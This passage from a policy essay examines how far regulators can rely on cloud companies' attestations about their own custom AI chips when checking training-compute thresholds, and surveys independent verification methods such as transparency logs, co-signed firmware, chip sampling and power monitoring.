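2,520 × 8 = 20,160

Both are far above the threshold. In January 2026 the department said it would consider some sales to China case by case, rather than expecting to refuse them. Among other conditions, the chip had to score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 8t easily exceeds the first limit and, at 6,528, exceeds the second by less than 1%. Trainium3, with bandwidth of about 4,900, falls under both. The US government has changed these rules repeatedly, so this comparison may soon be out of date.

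The export controls depend on where a chip goes, regardless of who owns it. An AI Factory in Riyadh requires a licence even if Amazon owns and controls every machine in it. If a Saudi company instead rented the same chips in Amazon's American data centres, no chip would leave the United States.

As of early 2026, remote access of that kind did not normally need a licence, even for a Chinese customer. However, the department had warned cloud companies in May 2025 that they might need one if they knew a customer from China would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department control remote access more generally.

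Sales to other clouds make both kinds of rule harder to enforce. When Google rents out a TPU, it knows where the chip is and which account is paying for it. If Oracle buys the chip and rents it out, Oracle has that information but Google may not. An attestation would not give Google that information, because the TPU's certificate could show that Google made the chip, but not which country it is in or who is renting it.

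## How far a regulator can rely on a firm's attestation of its own chips

A customer mostly wants to know whether Google or Amazon can keep its data private, but a regulator may have to check what one of these companies says about itself. For example, Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs that it designed and operates. If a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, Google has nearly all the records that would show whether the law covers a Gemini model.

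### What a regulator might want to know

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a cloud company can estimate how many operations a customer has used. It can multiply the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use, which requires little more than billing records. It can also read counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they executed, which is more accurate. On a TPU or Trainium chip, both estimates use the cloud company's records, and the counters also depend on the company's own hardware and firmware.

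A regulator might also want to know where the chips are. A chip could help prove its location by answering a random challenge from a server at a known place. If the signed answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates a software version of this check as feasible in the near term, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that current hardware lacks such mechanisms and that nobody can add them to chips without suitable firmware. For a TPU, Google would write this firmware and certify the key that signs the answers, so it could also certify a key in an ordinary computer closer to the server and have that computer answer in the TPU's place.

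Outsiders can find out who owns AI chips more easily than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

A regulator would need the cloud company's customer records, such as names, payment details and internet addresses, to find out who rents the chips. Customers can falsify many of these. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest deeper checks, like those banks make on high-risk clients, for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. When Google's own researchers use TPUs, the equivalent record is internal to Google.

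The hardest thing to establish is which model ran, because cloud companies normally cannot inspect their customers' code and data. Patterns of power use and network traffic may show whether a customer is training a model or answering users' questions. In one set of experiments, classifiers identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower in a commercial data centre, and that a 5% error rate may already be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. A hash of the model's weights in an attestation document would be only as reliable as the program that computed it.

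### The argument against relying on attestation alone

The case for doubting a company's attestation of its own chips has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attestation is worth no more to a regulator than the parties that sign it and verify it.
2. When Google or Amazon trains a model on its own chips in its own cloud, both of those parties answer to the company that the regulator is checking.
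3. That company may gain by misreporting.
4. The attestation alone therefore cannot settle a dispute between the regulator and the company.

A signed attestation is worth collecting even from a company that might lie, because the signature makes lying riskier. Suppose Google gives a regulator a signed list of its TPU firmware every month, and a former employee later produces firmware that was running in March but isn't on the March list. The firmware shows that the list was false, and the signature shows that Google issued it. Without such outside evidence, the attestation is worth no more than its signer and verifier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise finds that hardware attestation is most effective when combined with institutional and cryptographic checks.

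Whether the signer and the verifier both answer to the regulated company depends on who is training the model. If Google trains Gemini on TPUs in its own data centres, they both do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives government and international agencies as examples of verifiers, but in Google's system Google fills that role itself. If Anthropic is the regulated company and trains a model on Trainium2, Amazon signs the evidence. The signer is then a separate company, though not a fully independent one, because Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and profits when Anthropic uses more chips. AMD's signature in the TPU 8tx would also make the evidence less dependent on Google, but it would cover the host and not the work that the TPU performs.

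The claim that a company may gain by misreporting is the weakest of the three at present. A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations must publish safety documents, and according to the preamble to California's law, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Hiding a model from these rules would save Google little effort and risk a scandal. Google would have a much stronger motive to misreport under a law that required permission for a large training run, or a treaty that banned one. Even now, a company might want to hide a model it uses only internally, because competitors could learn from its disclosures.

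The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it applies only to disputes, in which the regulator already has some reason to doubt the company. It doesn't imply that Google or Amazon is likely to lie, or that a regulator should ignore their attestations in ordinary supervision. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about privacy when it made an exception for decisions by Google as a whole.

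### A training run that passes 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about a third of the TPU 8t's peak speed on 4-bit numbers. Together the chips perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and they reach the American threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

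Ten thousand chips pass the EU threshold in just under three days. This would be a modest project for Google, since that many chips is little more than 1% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

Many records would reveal the run. The table shows who controls each one when an outside developer rents the TPUs and when Google trains its own model.

| Record | What it would show | Controller if a developer rents the chips | Controller if Google trains the model |
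|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 10,000 chips in use for 29 days, or about 6.9 million chip-hours | Google, with invoices at the developer | Google, in its internal accounts |
| Chip counters and job scheduler | How hard the chips worked, and for which account | Google, with partial data at the developer | Google |
| Traffic between machines | That the chips were working on one job | Google | Google |
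| Electricity | A steady load of perhaps 10 megawatts or more | Google; the power company for the whole site | Google; the power company for the whole site |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | What the developer trained, and for how many steps | The developer | Google |
| Attestations | That the machines started approved software | Google | Google |
| Shipping records | That Google received the chips | Google and its suppliers | Google and its suppliers |

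When a developer rents Google's chips, a regulator can compare the developer's training logs with Google's bills. Either company would need the other's help to make a large lie match both records. When Google trains the model itself, the only outsiders listed in the table are the power company and the suppliers, who can't see what the chips are doing.

Satellites would not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 Nvidia H100s. A satellite might detect a separate building with 10,000 TPUs. On a campus that uses a gigawatt, a run on the same number of chips would account for about 1% of the load, and a satellite could not distinguish it from the other work.

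Google could avoid the threshold without hiding the run. It could admit that the chips were busy for 29 days but understate their average speed as 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, which would give a total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could not refute this from the electricity bill because, as Heim and colleagues note, power use does not rise in simple proportion to the work done. It would need readings from the chips' counters, which an attestation that the hosts had started the right software would not include.

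A regulator and a company could also accept the same records and still, in good faith, reach totals on opposite sides of 10²⁶ operations. The state laws add the computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, but they don't say in detail which of this work to count. Generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning can take a great deal of computing.

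### The cloud provider as an intermediary

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments should supervise AI developers partly through the cloud companies whose computers the developers rent. Governments already use banks and airlines in this way. A bank checks its customers' identities, keeps records and reports suspicious payments, so the state doesn't have to watch every account. A cloud company could do the same for large training runs, and there are far fewer sufficiently large cloud companies than banks.

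Under the proposal, a cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what customers declared, and cut off those who broke the rules. For example, a developer using Google's cloud might declare that it was training several small models. Google would compare this with its billing records and the traffic between the chips, and would report the developer if 10,000 chips had spent a month on one job. This check is useful against a dishonest customer because the cloud company has its own billing records, which are hard for customers to alter.

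The US government had begun to move in this direction. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that had fast enough connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster in the example would have just exceeded this threshold at the TPU 8t's peak speed on 4-bit numbers. The order was also meant to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

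The scheme loses most of its value when the cloud provider also develops the model. Google's cloud division would have to record, verify and if necessary switch off the work of Google's AI researchers, and both groups report to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues wrote that a provider and a developer in one company, or in a close partnership, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They also argued that a large technology company should not escape the rules by classing its own training as internal use.

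They suggested more outside scrutiny of these companies, with a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they proposed rules to keep clouds independent enough of the developers they serve, possibly by making operating licences depend on compliance. Banks are again a fair comparison. A bank can lend to its own affiliates, so supervisors inspect the bank itself. But a bank supervisor can also compare one bank's record of a payment with another's, whereas if Google trains a model on its own TPUs, there is no other party whose records a regulator could check.

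The problem has grown since 2024. In *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2025) describes large cloud companies that design their own chips, develop their own models and have close financial ties to other AI companies. She argues that governments should concentrate on how to verify trust in a cloud, and notes that AI computing policy has focused mainly on Nvidia's GPUs.

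### Why the company might tell the truth anyway

Regulators rely on companies' own figures in many industries, and they are often right to. Google and Amazon are publicly traded, with lawyers and auditors who want to avoid false statements. A lie about a major model could expose them to shareholder lawsuits, and to criminal charges if they told it to a federal agency.

The new AI laws add less to this than they appear to. They prohibit materially false statements about a model's catastrophic risks and about whether the developer follows its own safety framework. But they don't require developers to publish how much computing they used, so a company that wanted to stay under the threshold might never have to state a number. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. At an assumed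 price of $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $14 million, so these fines alone would not deter a large company.

Whistleblowers are probably a greater deterrent. Training a frontier model takes researchers, data-centre staff, managers and accountants, many of whom could later move to a competitor, so a run would be difficult to keep secret for years. A false total would be easier to hide, because hundreds of people might know about the run while only two or three know what the company told the regulator. The engineers would not notice anything wrong unless they saw the report.

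The employees best placed to notice a false attestation may also have weaker whistleblower protection. California's new frontier AI law protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes TPU firmware, or an accountant who sees an odd entry for 6.9 million chip-hours, may not qualify. Both could still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which remains in place. Illinois uses the same narrow definition, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

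Customers and rivals can also catch some lies. Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium in very large numbers, so its engineers know roughly what the chips can do. If Google released a model that was far better than its declared computing power could explain, rivals would notice and might complain. But better algorithms could also explain the difference, so the complaint would only be a reason to investigate.

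The strongest argument for relying on these companies is that there are so few of them. A regulator with 50 specialists could not watch thousands of small data centres, but it could put staff permanently inside a handful of companies, as bank supervisors do. Google also depends on other companies to manufacture its chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. A regulator with access to these suppliers' records could check the number of TPUs fairly well without relying on Google's word.

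Together, these pressures make a large and lasting deception by Google or Amazon unlikely, and they probably constrain the companies more than attestation does. They do much less to stop a company from reporting a total that is 10% too low. They also act slowly, so a regulator might learn the truth only after the company had trained and deployed the model.

### Whether the laws cover firmware and attestation

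None of the three state laws mentions chip firmware or attestation in its duties for developers. The table also includes the EU's AI Act and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025.

| Law | What it applies to | Independent check | Bearing on firmware or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | None required | Only through the developer's description of how it secures unreleased weights |
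| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | None required | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Yearly audit from 2028 | The same, but an auditor could ask for evidence |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure |
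| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Exported advanced chips | Mainly reports from exporters | Would require a way to verify location, possibly in firmware |

California's legislators considered going further by requiring independent audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The version they enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ but gives no method for checking whether a model has passed it. It does require the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department can only recommend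 changes, but the annual review is the clearest opportunity in any of the state laws to introduce a rule about evidence from chips.

New York's law takes effect on the same day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The list doesn't include chips, but the statement must also contain any other information the state's new AI office requires. The office belongs to New York's financial regulator, which has broad rulemaking powers under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office might be able to ask for an inventory of chips, although a developer could object that this goes beyond the purpose of the statement.

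Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before the governor signed it, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

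The audit checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework as required. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from internal and external threats. If Google's framework relied on Titan for this, an auditor could reasonably ask to see Titan's boot policies and firmware. But an auditor who accepted a description of Titan instead might still find that Google had complied.

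A developer that owns its cloud has fewer grounds to refuse an auditor's request for chip records. If Google trains a model on TPUs, the chip records are Google's own materials, and the auditor can ask for them under the same right of access. If Anthropic trains a model on Trainium, the auditor can see Anthropic's logs and invoices, but Amazon has the firmware and the chip counters, and the law gives an auditor of Anthropic no obvious right to demand anything from Amazon. For this purpose, a regulator may prefer that a single company hold the developer's records, the firmware and the chip counters.

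European regulators have broader powers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, and must document the computing it used. The Commission can demand information and request access to a model, including its source code. The duty to secure a model's physical infrastructure could in principle extend to firmware, but it doesn't require the company to prove its security to an outsider. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way of checking them.

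The Chip Security Act comes closest to regulating what a chip reports about itself. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before companies could export them, and exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill would cover an exported TPU fast enough to need a licence, but not a TPU in one of Google's American data centres, however large the model it was training. It also wouldn't stop a chipmaker from writing the firmware that reports the chip's location.

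### Treaty proposals and custom chips

Researchers who write about international agreements on AI rarely assume that companies or states will tell the truth, so their proposals help show how far a regulator can rely on attestation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that seven call for on-site inspectors, while only four include verification by the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to power off any AI chips whose use the treaty's technical body could not verify well enough. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that the chips stayed off.

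Under a rule like that, a state with many TPUs or Trainium chips could lose the use of them unless Google and Amazon produced better evidence than they do now. That risk might be a stronger incentive than any fine in the state laws.

The proposals contain little about custom chips in particular. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their analysis as independent of the type of accelerator. This is reasonable for inspections, cameras and power meters, which work in much the same way on any machine. It is less reasonable for checks that depend on a signature from the chip, because in Google's data centre a signature from Nvidia comes from another company, while a signature from Google comes from the operator itself. Ansari compares TEEs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, and considers the one in Nvidia's H100 the most relevant to governing AI, but includes no chip designed by a cloud company.

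*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that could report how large a workload was and how many accelerators had fast connections to one another. A regulator could use such reports to answer the question in the 10²⁶ example directly. Ansari considers this kind of hardware still at the research stage if it must count operations reliably even when its owner is dishonest. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. He considers billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection usable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that inspections could start immediately if states let inspectors into their data centres.

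### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the best-known case of a manufacturer using code to deceive a regulator, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 model year, with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during a test but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

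In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust, in a study for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. Both cars far exceeded the legal emissions limit, though they had passed in a laboratory. The report appeared in May 2014. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

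The case weakens several of the reassuring arguments about large companies. Volkswagen was a famous, closely regulated public company with a great deal to lose, yet its engineers maintained the deception for about six years. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee did tell California's regulators about the software against supervisors' instructions, but only in August 2015, when the road tests had already put the company under pressure.

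An attestation of the car's software would not have exposed the fraud, because the same code, with the same hash, ran in the laboratory and on the road. A regulator would have had to read the code or measure the exhaust on the road. TPU firmware could also have a genuine signature and a familiar hash, yet miscount operations under certain conditions.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails in other respects. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen, drive it and measure the nitrogen oxides in its exhaust with their own instrument. An outsider needs Google's permission to closely measure the heat and power draw of a TPU in its data centre, and neither is a count of operations. Volkswagen also had to deceive a test that somebody else carried out, whereas Google carries out its own measurements and would not need hidden software to report a false total.

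Volkswagen cheated because it could not sell its diesels unless they met the emissions limit, and they could not easily meet it. Google and Amazon do not yet face a comparable limit on training, and there is no public evidence that either has misreported the computing it used.

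## Ways to make the evidence less dependent on one firm

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen used an instrument Volkswagen had not made. A regulator has no such instrument yet for a TPU or Trainium chip in its maker's data centre, but companies and researchers have suggested several substitutes. Some would let outsiders read the software or have a say in approving it. Others would measure the machines from outside, without relying on the chips' own reports.

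### Published software images and transparency logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or laptop. Apple's position resembles Google's, because Apple designed the chips in the original PCC servers, signs their software and runs the service. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurements of every production release in a public, append-only log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks an attestation from the server and compares the measurements in it with the log. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

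If Apple wrote a release that copied users' messages, it would have to list the release in the log before any phone would use it. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so researchers could eventually read the harmful code, but the code might handle requests for almost three months first. Apple would also struggle to target one person with the release, because another company's relay hides the phone's internet address and Apple assigns servers without knowing who is asking.

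Apple's log makes the reference values public, and the user's phone acts as the verifier. Apple is still the endorser, though, and it signs the firmware and writes the phone software that makes the comparison. Google's ledger also lists hashes, but in September 2026 Google had only promised that phones would check the server's software.

Researchers can inspect much of PCC. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can download each release, check that the log is consistent, start a virtual server, send prompts to a demonstration model and modify the software. Apple has published the source code of some important components, and pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. According to *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, one of its researchers used these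 tools to find a flaw and received $150,000. Apple has fixed the flaw. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that it existed partly because attestation did not cover some files that could change a server's behaviour.

Researchers still have to trust Apple about the hardware, because they cannot open a production server. Apple also certifies the servers' identity keys, and phones would accept a false key if Apple certified it. For this reason, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), written when Apple had only announced the system, concluded that attestation would give users limited guarantees.

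As part of certifying its servers, Apple has several of its teams check them when they reach the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple also hired the accounting firm EY to examine its controls, and EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) found that they worked from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of three Apple teams must take part before Apple certifies a server, which should stop one dishonest employee but not the company. EY gave no opinion on the AI service itself, and under a notice at the front of the report, most outside readers may not rely on it.

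In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and tested the live service. They found that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that researchers cannot rebuild the software and get identical files. The live service also accepted a credential with an invalid signature, although the published source contains a check for this. The missing check is not serious by itself, because a request also needs a second, valid credential, and Apple may not have switched the check on yet. But it means that readers of the source cannot be sure which parts are active.

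Even with complete source code, someone would still have to work out what a program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, simulated a service in which PCC processes photographs. They wrote two programs and listed both in the log. Both passed every check and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small copy of the photograph almost perfectly. The experiment did not use Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps such data. In the real system, a researcher who read that program's software image might well notice what it did, but the phone's automatic check would not.

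In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak users' data, attestation depends on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. A forger would have to defeat both, so in this respect the servers at Google depend less on a single company than the ones Apple built. But Apple still approves all the software, and Husain and Nguyen point out that users must now trust hardware and firmware from more companies.

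The main drawback for Apple is that faults are harder to diagnose, because it gave up remote shells and general-purpose logs on PCC servers. Competitors can also study its software. Google or Amazon could publish less than Apple does, because tenants bring their own programs and only the firmware and hypervisor beneath them would need to be in the public log. A company that wanted to cheat could certify a false key or hide a backdoor in the chip, so it would probably keep harmful code out of the published images.

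### An independent verifier

Google's Confidential Space lets organisations run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to one another. Customers can now have Intel check the machine instead of Google. Suppose a bank keeps encrypted records in Amazon's cloud and wants a program in Google's cloud to analyse them:

1. The program starts in a VM inside an Intel TEE.
2. The Intel processor measures the VM, and the machine signs a report with a key that Intel has certified.
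3. Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel runs, checks the signature, confirms that Intel has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values.
4. If everything matches, Intel issues a signed token.
5. Amazon's access system checks the token, including the hash of the bank's chosen program, and releases the data.

Intel is both endorser and verifier here, and Amazon guards the data. But Google operates the machine and still supplies the reference values for the software beneath the bank's program. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group, explains that Intel's service downloads these values from Google and checks that Google signed them. It lists an attack on Google's store of these values as a threat, because Intel might then accept a VM with altered firmware.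 It recommends that Google require several people to approve any change to the store.

The reviewers tested the system in Google's production environment and found no major vulnerabilities. They also concluded that it "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google", which is too strong. Their own list of threats includes a Google insider who changes the reference values, and Google as a company could make the same change without breaking in. They judged that an attacker who controlled only Intel's service would still need an accomplice at Google.

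*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel's service became generally available for Confidential Space in June 2026. It lists Nvidia's H100 among the supported accelerators but does not mention TPUs. Each check needs only a few signatures and comparisons, so it takes very little computing. The larger drawback is a new dependency on Intel, because a failure there could stop a bank from opening its own data.

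If Google used the same service for TPUs, it would presumably certify the device keys and supply the reference values. It could then list the hash of harmful firmware as a reference value, or use a false key to report a harmless hash. Either way, Intel would follow its procedure correctly and still approve the TPU, because both facts it checked came from Google.

Even then, an outside verifier could keep a dated copy of every reference value, which Google could not later alter, and refuse a value that Google had listed for only one customer. A stronger check needs at least one fact from someone other than Google. An auditor could compile the firmware from source code and calculate the hash itself, or watch the factory register each TPU's key. On the TPU 8tx, AMD's signature provides such a fact about the host but not about the TPU.

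### A second signature on firmware

A company could design its chip to load only firmware that someone outside the company had also signed. Caliptra already requires signatures from the vendor and the owner, and a designer could add a third key or give the owner's key to an auditor. The factory would burn a hash of the auditor's public key into the chip's fuses, and the ROM would check both signatures at every start. This would split the firmware signer's role, so Google could no longer install an update on its own.

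Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple do not appear to have given an auditor or regulator such a key. The closest existing practice is probably the rule that three Apple teams must take part in certifying PCC servers, but Apple employs all three.

At a minimum, the auditor would keep a copy of each update and sign it without reading it. This would take minutes and would prevent secret firmware, because an outsider would have a copy of everything the chips could run. In a fuller review, the auditor would read the source code, compile it and compare the result with the file Google wanted signed. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute. If each monthly update needed as much work, the auditor would spend 1,200 person-days a year, the work of five or six full-time reviewers. Google could easily afford that, but few people outside the company would know the chip well enough to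 do the work.

#### Emergency patches

A review can also delay an urgent repair. When Google reported the flaw in AMD's microcode check, AMD took more than two months to send its customers a fix, so an extra week for an auditor's review would have made little difference. But a week would be far too long if criminals were already using a flaw to steal models.

The auditor could have someone on duty at all hours who signs an emergency patch immediately and keeps a copy, with a full review to follow. This would be better than letting the company skip the second signature in an emergency, because the company would then decide what counts as an emergency. Harmful code might run for a few days, but the auditor would have the evidence and could refuse to sign further updates until the company removed the code.

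The chip would also need to reject old firmware that the auditor had signed before anyone knew of its flaws.

#### Liability

Customers might sue the auditor as well as Google if a signed update disabled thousands of chips, or if attackers got in while the auditor was still reading the patch. An auditor would therefore want to limit what it promised by signing. EY did this with its report on PCC, which has a notice that requires outside readers to give up any claims against EY.

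A regulator would want someone to be accountable for the signature, but an auditor with unlimited liability would either refuse the work or take months to review every update. A workable compromise might be to hold the auditor responsible for following an agreed procedure and protecting its key, but not for every flaw it missed.

#### A veto in a government's hands

A regulator that held the second key could block any update. It could not install its own firmware, since the chip would also require Google's signature, but it could refuse to sign a security fix until Google added a feature that the government wanted. It might also leave chips in a rival country unpatched. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid such chips, and the agency's key would be an attractive target for spies. If the agency lost the key, nobody could update the chips.

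Spreading the power among several organisations would reduce these dangers. For example, a chip might require signatures from Google and any two of three auditors in different countries. No single government could then block or approve an update alone, and the system would still work if one auditor lost its key. A law could also list the permitted reasons for refusing to sign and set a deadline. These rules would not help if a government secretly ordered both Google and the auditors under its authority to sign the same harmful update.

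A determined company could also defeat shared signing without breaking any signature. It could put the harmful function in the silicon, or get approval for firmware that behaves differently when it reads a certain configuration file. It could also make some chips without the auditor's key in their fuses, and somebody would have to examine the chips to catch that.

### Opening a random sample of chips

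An inspector could choose chips at random from a data centre, open them in a laboratory and compare their circuits with a reference design. This would test the endorser's most basic claim, that the chip is what its certificate describes. Inspectors don't need to open every chip. If 1% of a large fleet deviates from the design, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being normal. The chance that 300 chips include at least one deviating chip is

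1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

A sample of 300 chips is enough whether the fleet has 100,000 chips or a million, because the required sample size depends on the share of chips that deviate and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If only 0.1% deviate, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 chips for the same confidence.

The most doubtful assumption is that the inspection recognises every deviation. An accelerator can have more than 100 billion transistors, and a backdoor might need only a few hundred gates. If the laboratory notices half of the deviating chips it opens, the probability falls to

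1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

If it notices one in ten, the figure is only 26%.

The company must also be unable to influence which chips are sampled. The inspector needs to have a complete list of the chips, choose from it at random, and take the chosen chips away before anyone can swap them. If Google kept altered TPUs in a building whose chips were not on the list, the inspector would have no chance of finding one, however many chips they opened.

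The reference design must be trustworthy too. If Google put the same backdoor in every TPU and in the design files it gave the inspector, every chip would match the files. Public designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra solve this problem only for the small part of the chip they describe.

Sampling is also better at detecting some kinds of cheating than others. A company that wanted to falsify the operation counts of 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million would have to alter 1% of the fleet, so a sample of 300 chips would probably expose it. To steal one customer's model, it might need to alter only the 64 chips that the customer rents. In a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 300 would include any of those chips only about 17.5% of the time.

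No regulator is known to inspect AI chips in this way. Fraunhofer AISEC exposed the silicon of OpenTitan chips to prepare attacks on them, not to compare a random sample with a design. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components of every PCC server before it seals the case at the factory. The images should reveal a swapped or added part, but probably not a small change to the circuits inside a chip. Apple also makes the comparison itself. A full inspection destroys the chips. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, 300 chips would cost $6 million, and the laboratory work could easily cost more.

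### Power measurements

Firmware can report a false count, but the chip still needs electricity to do the work. A regulator could attach its own sensor to the power supply and infer the chip's activity without relying on the chip's own reports. The regulator or its contractor would then produce the evidence, unlike in any of the previous proposals.

The experiments so far have used GPUs. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The moments when the system updated the model's weights made training especially recognisable. Gargiulo also recorded 680 traces of training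 disguised as inference in four ways. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes the method as robust against many of these disguises but not all.

A regulator can also compare power use with the work the company declares, without having to anticipate every form of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor learned the declared work's pattern of current and raised an alarm when the current no longer matched. It caught all 188 attempts to hide short periods of training among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

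That is an impressive result for one GPU, but a data centre would have many more. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised false alarms at that rate, the regulator would receive

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour.

The rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. The regulator could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger thousands of monitors at once.

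The initial recording, which gives the monitor its baseline for declared work, is the more serious weakness. If the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss the same kind of training. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and repeat it when the company changed its software.

A single meter for the whole data centre would be much easier than a sensor on every chip, which would be expensive to install and require the company's cooperation. In most large training runs the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* modelled a data centre running training and inference together, and concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. A satellite that estimates only the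 total load could not detect it. The company could disguise the rhythm, though the study found this would be expensive, or it might avoid the rhythm by training in a way that doesn't keep the chips in step. The study was a model, so the method still needs testing at a working site.

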